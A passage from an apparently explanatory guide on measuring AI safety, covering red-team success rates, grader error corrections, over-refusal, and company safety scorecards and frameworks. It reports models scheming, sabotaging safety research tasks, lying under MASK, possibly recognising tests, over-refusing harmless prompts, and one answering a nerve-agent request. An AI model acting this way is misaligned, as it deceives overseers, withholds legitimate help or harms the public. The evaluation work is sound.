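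Naik's study has a similar gap. The paper describes sending every prompt both as a single message and in a three-turn version, but the dashboard describes the three-turn version as a follow-up to failures. Neither explains how the single-message and three-turn results are combined into one success rate. An author can avoid this by saving each answer in its own row, with its prompt, attempt number, time and settings, and by publishing the rule for calculating the success rate from those rows.

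### Grading the answers and checking the grader

Before grading, the author has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful whenever the model tried to comply, or only when it is good enough to hurt somebody. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from an earlier paper or left it to the grading software.

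The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. The same researchers ran eight common graders on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under one type of attack, and the attack success rates for each model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers had labelled all the answers by hand and found rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Raising the cutoff on a five-point scale from 3 to the top score lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

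A grader can also flag about the right number of answers while missing most of the harmful ones. In the same experiment, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 answers and the human labelled 48 harmful, but only 13 answers were in both groups. The tool missed many answers about misinformation, for which it has no category, and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The pattern-matcher in Naik's pipeline could also flag refusals for the words they contain, and Haiku can't correct this because the pattern-matcher's verdict is final.

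So the author must grade a sample by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and count two kinds of error separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. The sample should cover every model, because a judge may grade one model's style less accurately than another's. It should also cover the attacks in the study, since strange prompts produce strange answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four specialised safety judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on answers to adversarial prompts. The test concentrated on difficult cases, because people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, but a success rate depends on how such cases are graded.

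Two people should label at least part of the sample, and the report should say what they know about the subject. Wan and colleagues used a single annotator and acknowledge that someone who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. LLM judges have similar limits. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe financial advice.

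Sending harmful text to a commercial model for grading can also get the author's account suspended. The coin-flip study avoided proprietary models because this happened often enough to be a problem. Using a judge with downloadable weights removes this risk, and the judge stays the same for the whole study.

### A worked calculation

Suppose, in an invented run on Naik's design, that a model fulfils 20 of the 400 adversarial requests. The observed rate p is 20/400, or 5%. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different count, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. With n prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

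centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centred on 5.4% with a half-width of 2.2 percentage points, so it runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. The study's target is a rate below 5%, which falls inside that interval, so this run does not show whether the model meets it.

Even this interval is too narrow if many of the prompts are variations on one another. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 400 prompts then provide about as much information as 210 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2.8% to 8.8%.

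**Categories.** Spreading 400 prompts evenly over 22 categories gives about 18 per category. If none of the 18 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit found by solving (1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05. A category with a true rate of 5% would show no successes 40% of the time. Testing seven models in 22 categories produces 154 of these small samples per run, and some will look alarming or reassuring by chance.

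Naik's paper describes its election interference results inconsistently. It calls the average failure rate of 5.66% robust and consistent "across every model and every week", but one of its tables marks the category as having a persistent upward trend. The paper also gives the average after eight runs as 6.52%, and the two averages together imply that none of the seven models failed a single election prompt in the ninth run.

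The most alarming result in the study rests on even fewer cases. The pipeline continued a twentieth of the attacks, about 20 per model, for ten turns and measured how much the failure rate rose per turn, which Naik calls drift. One extra failed conversation out of 20 raises the failure rate by 5 percentage points, or 0.56 per turn over the nine steps from the first turn to the tenth. The published values match this arithmetic exactly. GPT-4o Mini's record drift of +1.67 on 22 May, in what the paper calls a "watershed run", therefore reflects three extra failed conversations, and even one would exceed the study's target of 0.5.

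**Rare harms.** Small samples are worst at ruling out rare events. If all 400 prompts failed to get a harmful answer, that would be good evidence against a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass only 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 67% of the time. Kaur, in a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, uses old and simple mathematics to calculate that reducing the chance of a false pass below 5% takes about 3,000 independent prompts for a rate of 0.1%, and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. An author therefore has good reason to report "no failures in 400, so the rate on prompts like these is probably below 0.75%" instead of "no failures".

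**Judge error.** Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 5%, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Of the 400 answers, 20 are harmful and 380 are harmless. On average, the judge flags 19 harmful answers and 11.4 harmless ones, 30.4 in all, and reports a rate of 7.6%. Even with a good judge, more than a third of the flags are wrong because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

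Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.076 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.046/0.92 = 5%.

With this judge, a perfectly safe model would still score 3%. Nobody has measured the error rates of Naik's judges, but if they were the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would fall from 3.79% to about 0.9% and GPT-4o Mini's from 8.42% to about 5.9%. GPT-4o Mini's score would then be nearly seven times Gemini 2.5 Flash's, instead of about twice.

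The correction adds uncertainty, because the author only has estimates of the judge's error rates. If those estimates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from zero to about 9% in this example. An author who ignored the judge and hand-graded 200 random answers from the run would do slightly better, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0% if ten were harmful. Hand-grading all 400 gives the original 3.3% to 7.6%. It is therefore better to read the answers for one run of one model. A judge becomes worth using for something like Naik's 21,200 adversarial prompts.

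Finding enough harmful answers to label is also hard, since a random sample of 200 contains only about ten at this rate. Using harmful answers from another model helps only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the formula indiscriminately, because the variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. The denominator is 0.92 here, but for a poor judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity it is 0.2, which makes the standard error five times as large as the same data would give with a perfect judge.

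### Comparing with a baseline

A rate of 5% means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is another model tested on the same day with the same prompts, settings and judge. Even this comparison is difficult with a small sample. If the first model fulfils 20 of 400 requests and the other fulfils 12, the difference could easily be chance. Because both models answer the same prompts, a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which they differed, can detect smaller differences with the same data.

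Naik's results don't show that the top-ranked model is better than the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with a failure rate of 3.79% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 4.00%, but Flash's average includes the run of 17 April, when most models did well and Opus 4.7 was not yet in the study. In the five runs they shared, Opus 4.7 had 80 failures and Flash had 81. The gap between Flash and GPT-4o Mini is much more convincing. Over six shared runs, Flash had 91 failures and GPT-4o Mini had 200. Comparisons between the companies are less reliable because both OpenAI models dated from 2024 and the Claude models from 2026.

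An author who finds few failures needs a different baseline, a model known to produce the harmful behaviour. If the prompts rarely produce that behaviour in this model either, they were too weak to show anything about the product. Kaur notes that AI companies often build such models but almost never report how their tests performed on them. Outsiders can use an old downloadable model with weak safeguards. For harmful instructions, it also helps to check what a user could find with an ordinary internet search. AISI does this by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

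### Publishing the data, the code and the limits

The report should come with the prompts, the answers, every judge verdict, the human labels and the code, except for material that would mainly help attackers. A reader should be able to recompute each headline figure from these files. The report should also give exact counts, which matter more than decimal places. In nine public safety disclosures from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both its numerator and denominator.

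Publishing counts also lets readers catch mistakes. Naik presents Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on 22 May as the only one in the study with no false refusals and an attack success rate below 8%. But the table shows that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.78% of harmless prompts, or seven across nine runs, so at least two runs had no false refusals. Its attack success rate never went above 7.5%, so those runs also meet both conditions. An author can find errors like this by having a friend recalculate the figures behind every superlative before publication.

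The code and the text should also describe the same study. Naik's dashboard lists six models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the paper reports on seven and includes neither. The dashboard text probably dates from an earlier plan, but someone trying to repeat the work would have to guess which description to follow.

A report should state limits next to the claims they affect. Naik's paper advises companies on which models to deploy, but its disclaimer comes several pages later, after the references. AISI says nobody should draw strong claims from its automated tests alone, and it follows up surprising results with human experts. A lone author without access to experts can at least read all the flagged answers behind the main finding.

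### How faults show in a finished report

**Silent model updates.** A company can change the model behind a product name without telling anyone. The warning signs in a report are a brand name with no version and a single average covering many weeks. A graph over time doesn't reliably reveal an update if the prompts change too. Between 12 and 14 April, all four models then in Naik's study scored much better. GPT-4o Mini's rate fell from 10% to 5.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7% to 2.75%. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have improved two models each in the same two days. The pipeline draws new prompts for each run, so the second set was probably easier, though a change in the judge could have had the same effect. Repeating a fixed core of prompts in every run and including one downloadable model, which cannot change, would help separate these causes. If that model's score on the fixed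 prompts changes by more than chance would explain, the judge or the pipeline has changed.

**Prompts the model was trained on.** RedBench includes AdvBench, HarmBench and other sets that have been public for years, so any developer could have trained its models to refuse those exact requests. A report with this fault typically shows very low failure rates on well-known test sets and includes no new prompts. Testers can address this by rewording some of the prompts, translating them or changing their tense, writing some new ones, and reporting the results separately. A model that refuses the well-known version but answers the reworded one has learned to refuse only the familiar wording. Naik's study has no such comparison, so it may overstate the safety of some models more than others.

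**A judge may share the model's errors.** The warning sign is a judge from the same company as one of the models, with no human labels. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark and the closest of the three to red teaming, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own model family. But *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, found little or no favouritism in judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the effect came mainly from Google's judges.

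Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges marking a wrong answer as right because they would have given it themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Adding a second judge has limited benefit, since in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) two different kinds of judge shared most of their confident errors. In Naik's study, Claude Haiku graded three Claude models, whose false refusal rates were about 1%, against 8% to 18% for the other models. A modest bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but without human labels nobody can tell how much of it is real.

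**No measure of over-refusal.** A report that ranks models only by attack success rate may rank the least useful model first, because a chatbot that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Naik's study also measured how often models refused harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rate but refused about one harmless prompt in six, and one in four in the final run. The final-run figure comes from 100 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

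**Some reports present tests of the bare model as tests of the product.** Their methods sections refer to an API, but their conclusions are about a chatbot, whose instructions and filters the test left out. Naik's paper advises firms on what to deploy in "customer-facing" services, but such a service would have its own system prompt, filters and users, none of which the study tested.

The opposite mistake is to treat refusals as proof that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated four older models' knowledge with harmless chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with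 fewer than 15% of the requests. But o1 had answered at least 70% of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini about 45%, so a user who got past o1's safeguards would have reached a more knowledgeable model. An author with an ordinary account can run both tests.

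## Rating companies from their public documents

People who write scorecards work from public documents and other people's reports, so a company can't stop them by closing an account or withdrawing credits. But they have to decide how to score a company that has published nothing on a subject.

### Making a scorecard

It helps to rate a narrow set of documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies on their safety frameworks alone. The study was done at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, whose first rating, in 2024, had also counted system cards and research papers. Some companies publish many more of those than others, which could have biased the scores towards larger companies.

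Each criterion needs a written rule for what earns points, worded so that a reader can check it against the text. "The framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area" can be checked this way, but "the company takes risk seriously" relies on the scorer's judgment. SaferAI uses seven steps from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions a practice, 25% if it partly addresses it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so a second person should score at least a sample, as with the answers in a test report.

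The author should save the supporting passage and a dated copy of the document for every score. SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. One person can't write that much, but can use the same format with 15 criteria instead of 65.

Before publication, each company should receive its draft scores and a deadline for pointing out mistakes or missing documents. The author should publish any replies, list the companies that sent none, and change a score only for evidence that readers can also see.

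The scorecard also needs a cut-off date, because companies rewrite their documents. SaferAI revised its study in March 2026, but its scores for Anthropic are still based on version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had replaced in February.

### How weights can decide the ranking

Suppose company A scores 80 on risk assessment and 20 on security, and company B scores 50 and 55. With equal weights, B leads by 52.5 to 50. If risk assessment counts for 60% and security for 40%, A leads by 56 to 52. The order changes when the weight on risk assessment passes about 54%, and few authors could justify choosing 60% over 50%. An author who can't should publish both scores for each company and not claim that either is better overall. The average also hides A's very weak security, which may matter more to a reader than the ranking.

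The choice of weights can also change the ranking in real scorecards. SaferAI weights risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance at 25% each, and Meta's framework scores 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. If treatment counted for 40% and the other areas for 20% each, DeepMind would score 21.6% and Meta 21.0%.

Weights are harder to see when a score is built from other scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) rated how well companies set a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Three criteria about defining the tolerance made up 80% of this score, and the process for choosing it made up 20%. xAI scored 90%, 75% and 50% on the three criteria and 0% on the process, for a total of 57%, while Anthropic's total was 7%.

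In SaferAI's later study, no company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. xAI had replaced its draft framework in the meantime, but one criterion had also changed, from whether a company had defined its tolerance for "most" risks to whether it had done so for "all" of them in SaferAI's version. Separating the effects of the two changes would require scoring xAI's old draft by the new criterion.

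METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same twelve frameworks component by component without scoring them.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. He listed actions that AI companies should take to prevent extreme risks, then used public evidence to score the companies on whether they were taking those actions. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me", although a friend did most of the web development. He had wanted public attention for it, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it, so he launched mainly to collect feedback and decide whether to continue.

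Stein-Perlman got plenty of feedback on the criteria. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote a detailed critique, objecting that the criteria concentrated on AI systems escaping human control and neglected biological weapons, gave too many points for voluntary promises, and counted work on one alignment technique several times. Another commenter found a contradiction in the rules on releasing models. The rules offered companies credit for publishing a model's weights after a good risk assessment, but other criteria required safeguards that nobody can enforce once the weights are public. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw but didn't think fixing it would change any company's score.

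He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. This is how AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven companies on 13 July, in percentages:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
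| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing risk information | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to be well behaved while working against its developer's safety measures. Scheming still has more weight than misuse in the new version, 21% to 12%, so the first critic's main objection still applies. Stein-Perlman was open about his priorities. He begins the home page with his worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he describes the scores and weights there as largely judgement calls.

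The order of the top three is fairly robust to changes in the category weights. With equal weights, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. DeepMind's planning score would let it match Anthropic only if planning counted for about 39% of the total instead of 6%. The scores themselves are harder to interpret. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), one reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean, and another asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design.

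### Checking whether test reports support their conclusions

The scorecard recorded whether companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman also read the test reports. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he announced a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to cover them. He said it was almost the only analysis of such tests he knew of.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies reported high scores and concluded that the model was safe without explaining why. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI considered the first of four biology tests nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that o3 fell short of its High threshold for biological risk, and did not say what result would have changed its mind. DeepMind published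 results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cybersecurity results were better because they were low enough to suggest safety, although DeepMind gave no threshold for those either.

He also argued that companies underestimated their models' abilities by testing them badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, whereas the previous version had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better method, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

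Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. They are good evidence that serious underestimates happen, but they don't show how often. He thought Meta's model was harmless in this respect. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he also doubted that test results much affected companies' decisions.

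Anyone can check whether a system card states what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, and report if it doesn't.

### A close reading of xAI's framework

xAI published its final safety framework in August 2025, and Stein-Perlman called it dreadful. He concentrated on the numbers. xAI would accept the risk of losing control of a model if the model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of lying, was below 50%. MASK gives a model a reason to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. In one item, the model works for a zoo's marketing team in 2022 and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

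Stein-Perlman argued that whether a model lies when instructed to has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals could also recognise the test and behave well, so a low score would not be reassuring. He also thought 50% was far too high, even if the test measured the right thing.

He was just as critical of the safeguards. xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its most important model information, but gave no evidence. He suggested that an auditor could inspect the security and comment publicly without revealing the details. xAI also said it had added protections against misuse to Grok 4, but he found that the model still answered a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it later stopped doing so.

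A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to the card, this was not a serious concern because xAI did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. But the framework's limit had no exception for coding models. This is the most damaging fact, and readers can check it in xAI's two documents, whatever they think of MASK. The argument about security is weaker because it rests partly on Stein-Perlman's view of what a company like xAI could plausibly achieve.

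When he reposted the critique to his newsletter about a week later, he wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreements, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing.

SaferAI scored the same framework at 16% overall, but ranked xAI second of twelve for modelling how risks could lead to harm. As Stelling and colleagues say, SaferAI's criteria check whether a framework contains a practice, not whether the practice is any good. A company could get a good mark for having a threshold that is far too high, and only a close reader would notice.

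### The end of AI Lab Watch

According to a notice on the site's home page, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. When he launched it, he had asked for an institutional home for it. Planning for a successor is easier before the author wants to stop.

AI Lab Watch's data was still in use after the project ended. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute used the project's record of companies' safety research in its own index, though it had to add the papers published since the last update. The scores on the site went out of date sooner, because several companies rewrote their frameworks in the months after the project ended. A visitor who misses the notice on the site could still take the old ranking for a current one.

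### SaferAI's twelve frameworks

SaferAI had more people check each judgement. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low mark partly reflects how young the AI industry is.

Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. Each criterion carries about 1.5% of the total on average, so raising the scores on three criteria from 25% to 50% would add more than a percentage point.

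The more useful figure is the researchers' "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary framework would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. That score was 51%, so a company could score nearly three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. This is a good answer to companies that call such commitments impractical, but it concerns only what companies write down. The researchers merely assume that a better framework goes with lower risk.

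The ceiling was highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis, at 28%. The risk analysis figure may be too low, because OpenAI alone also scored 28% there. The two scores should match only if hardly any company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that area.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They publish the reasons for its scores, so readers can check them.

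### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates whole companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get the overall score.

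| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
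| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, so they could respond to things a fixed checklist might miss, such as the decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to weaken or abandon their promises to pause development unilaterally. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate a company's grade or see how far the experts disagreed.

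The letter grades exaggerate some small differences in score. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3 and the table seems to round every score down, so C is the consistent grade. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so 0.02 points determined whether it kept that grade.

Letter grades attract attention, which Stein-Perlman's percentages largely did not. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a *Fortune* article about the previous edition, opened with a joke about companies not wanting this report card on the fridge.

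Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. Scorecards can also disagree because they measure different things. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch and the institute also counted things like safety research, and both put DeepMind well ahead.

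### Simula's reading of a system card

In 2026, Simula, a Norwegian research institute, closely read one Anthropic system card to judge the reporting rather than the models, and gave no score. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable in the public API. They also thought the card played down bad news. It put a reassuring headline above the results of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for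 GPT-5.5.

The comparison with earlier cards was especially useful on contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, but it had dropped some details that its earlier cards included, a change that a rating of only the latest cards would not have shown.

### Do scorecards reward disclosure more than safety?

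Scorecards can favour companies that publish a lot over companies that are careful in private. When AI Lab Watch launched, commenters thought it underrated Google's security, given the company's long experience of protecting valuable systems. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but knew of no objective way to measure Google's security from public information. In his July 2025 table, about three-quarters of xAI's very low overall score came from sharing risk information. The Future of Life Institute also lists answering its own survey as an indicator.

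Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework exists partly so that outsiders can hold the company to it. Outsiders can't check a practice that the company has never written down, so a low mark is fair even if the staff are careful in private. Disclosure can also have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

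This defence is convincing for a scorecard of public commitments but weak for a headline that names the safest company. It also works less well for security, where publishing the details could help attackers. The institute left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, but this shields any company that neglects that protection. AI Lab Watch made preparation for extreme security 12% of the overall score and gave no company more than 5% of the marks for it, but scoring silence as failure penalises companies that have good reasons to be discreet.

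Raters don't have to give companies much credit for promises alone. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that only Anthropic says it wants to protect its models from theft by governments, but argues that this isn't really credible without more of a plan. Evidence from outside the companies also helps. The institute bases its grades for current harms on public benchmarks and reported incidents, and it gave Alibaba Cloud a C- in that category even though the company failed on risk assessment.

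Some companies can avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. Six companies, including Mistral, promised a framework in 2024 but had not published one, so they do not appear in SaferAI's ranking. Cohere did publish one and came last. An author can prevent this by listing every company that made the promise.

It also helps to mark missing evidence as "unknown" and give the score as a range. Suppose a company averages 50% on seven of ten equally weighted criteria and has published nothing about the other three. Its score is 35% if silence counts as zero and 65% if it counts as full marks. If a competitor's range overlaps with this one, the public documents don't show which company is ahead.

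## Writing a safety framework without a developer behind it

Some outsiders write their own safety framework instead of scoring the ones companies have written, usually because they think the companies' versions are weak or overlook a risk. This needs no account and no computing budget. But a framework consists of commitments, and an outsider can't commit a company to anything. The most an outsider can produce is a draft that a company could adopt, with gaps for the facts only the company knows and the decisions only it can make.

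### What a usable framework contains

When a test result is worse than anyone expected, staff with a usable framework can look up what the result means, what has to happen next and who decides. A framework needs eight elements to make this possible. An outsider can write part of each, and the organisation that adopts the framework has to supply the rest. That organisation may be the developer or a *deployer*, an organisation that uses somebody else's model in its own work.

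| Element | What an outsider can write | What only the developer or deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The products, users and harms that the text covers | A full list of models in use, including internal ones |
| Risk model | The steps from a model's ability to a real harm, drawn from published research | Usage logs, past incidents, knowledge of unreleased models |
| Indicators | Tests that anyone can run, with scoring rules | Results for versions without safeguards, counts of actual misuse |
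| Thresholds | Proposed numbers, with reasons | The level of risk the company accepts |
| Safeguards | Known measures, and how well each has to work | The money and staff to build and run them |
| Evidence required | Sample sizes, human checks, who repeats the tests | Access for the testers, and the raw results |
| Decision-maker | The powers and independence that the role needs | The name of a person who has accepted the job |
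| Consequence | A rule of the form "if this happens, stop that until..." | The authority to stop a release or withdraw a product |

Outside authors can complete most of what the upper rows require, but very little of what the last two do. A text without a decision-maker and a consequence is a list of recommendations, and may still be worth publishing if it is labelled as one.

Authors can take their risk vocabulary from ISO 31073:2022, an international standard that is free to read, instead of inventing terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does this. The survey also separates measures that make harm less likely or less severe from ones that only transfer or accept the risk. A contract that makes users liable for misuse transfers risk to them, so it doesn't belong in a list of safeguards.

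### Turning an acceptable risk into a threshold

The link between a test score and a real danger is the hardest part to write. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from aviation and nuclear power. The method starts with a risk tolerance, which the US aviation regulator sets at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator sets one for AI, so the paper asks each developer to state its own, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

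The developer then needs two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* tracks the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks or the number of real incidents. A *key control indicator* tracks how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get past them. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

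Tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold depend on one another, so choosing any two fixes the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups a year try to use a model to attack infrastructure, and that a model at the risk threshold gives each group a 1% chance of success if it answers their questions. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the safeguards fail against a share *f* of the groups, it is

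1 − (1 − 0.01*f*)²⁰⁰

To keep this at 10%, *f* can be at most about 5.3%, which becomes the control threshold. If the next model doubles each group's chance of success to 2%, the safeguards can fail against at most 2.6% of the groups.

An outsider can estimate *f* by red teaming but can only guess the number of groups. If there are 2,000 groups, the limit for the original model falls from 5.3% to about 0.5%. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a control threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance. An author who proposes a threshold should therefore publish the guesses behind it and show how much the threshold changes when those guesses change.

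SaferAI, where most of the researchers worked, admits in its summary that the framework isn't yet fully adequate, because the authors simplified it for readers in AI. Thresholds should depend on how a company deploys a model as well as on what the model can do, because a model that runs in a million copies is riskier than the same model in a closed trial.

The framework is firmer about people. Each risk has a *risk owner*, a senior manager who answers for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the risk owners but makes none of their decisions, the board oversees both, and auditors check the process. For each risk, a register records:

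- the owner
- the level of risk before and after safeguards
- the risk indicators
- the control indicators and the state of the safeguards
- which risk level calls for which control level
- a plan of action with dates and resources

If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the developer pauses development. An outsider can design this register in an afternoon, and a small deployer could keep it on one page, but only the organisation can name its owner.

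Campos and colleagues also argue that testing for dangerous abilities stops being enough once a model has them. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong evidence of this for language models. SEVERANT and SEED 4.1, the individual projects described below, both claim to offer a way to get it.

### METR's example framework

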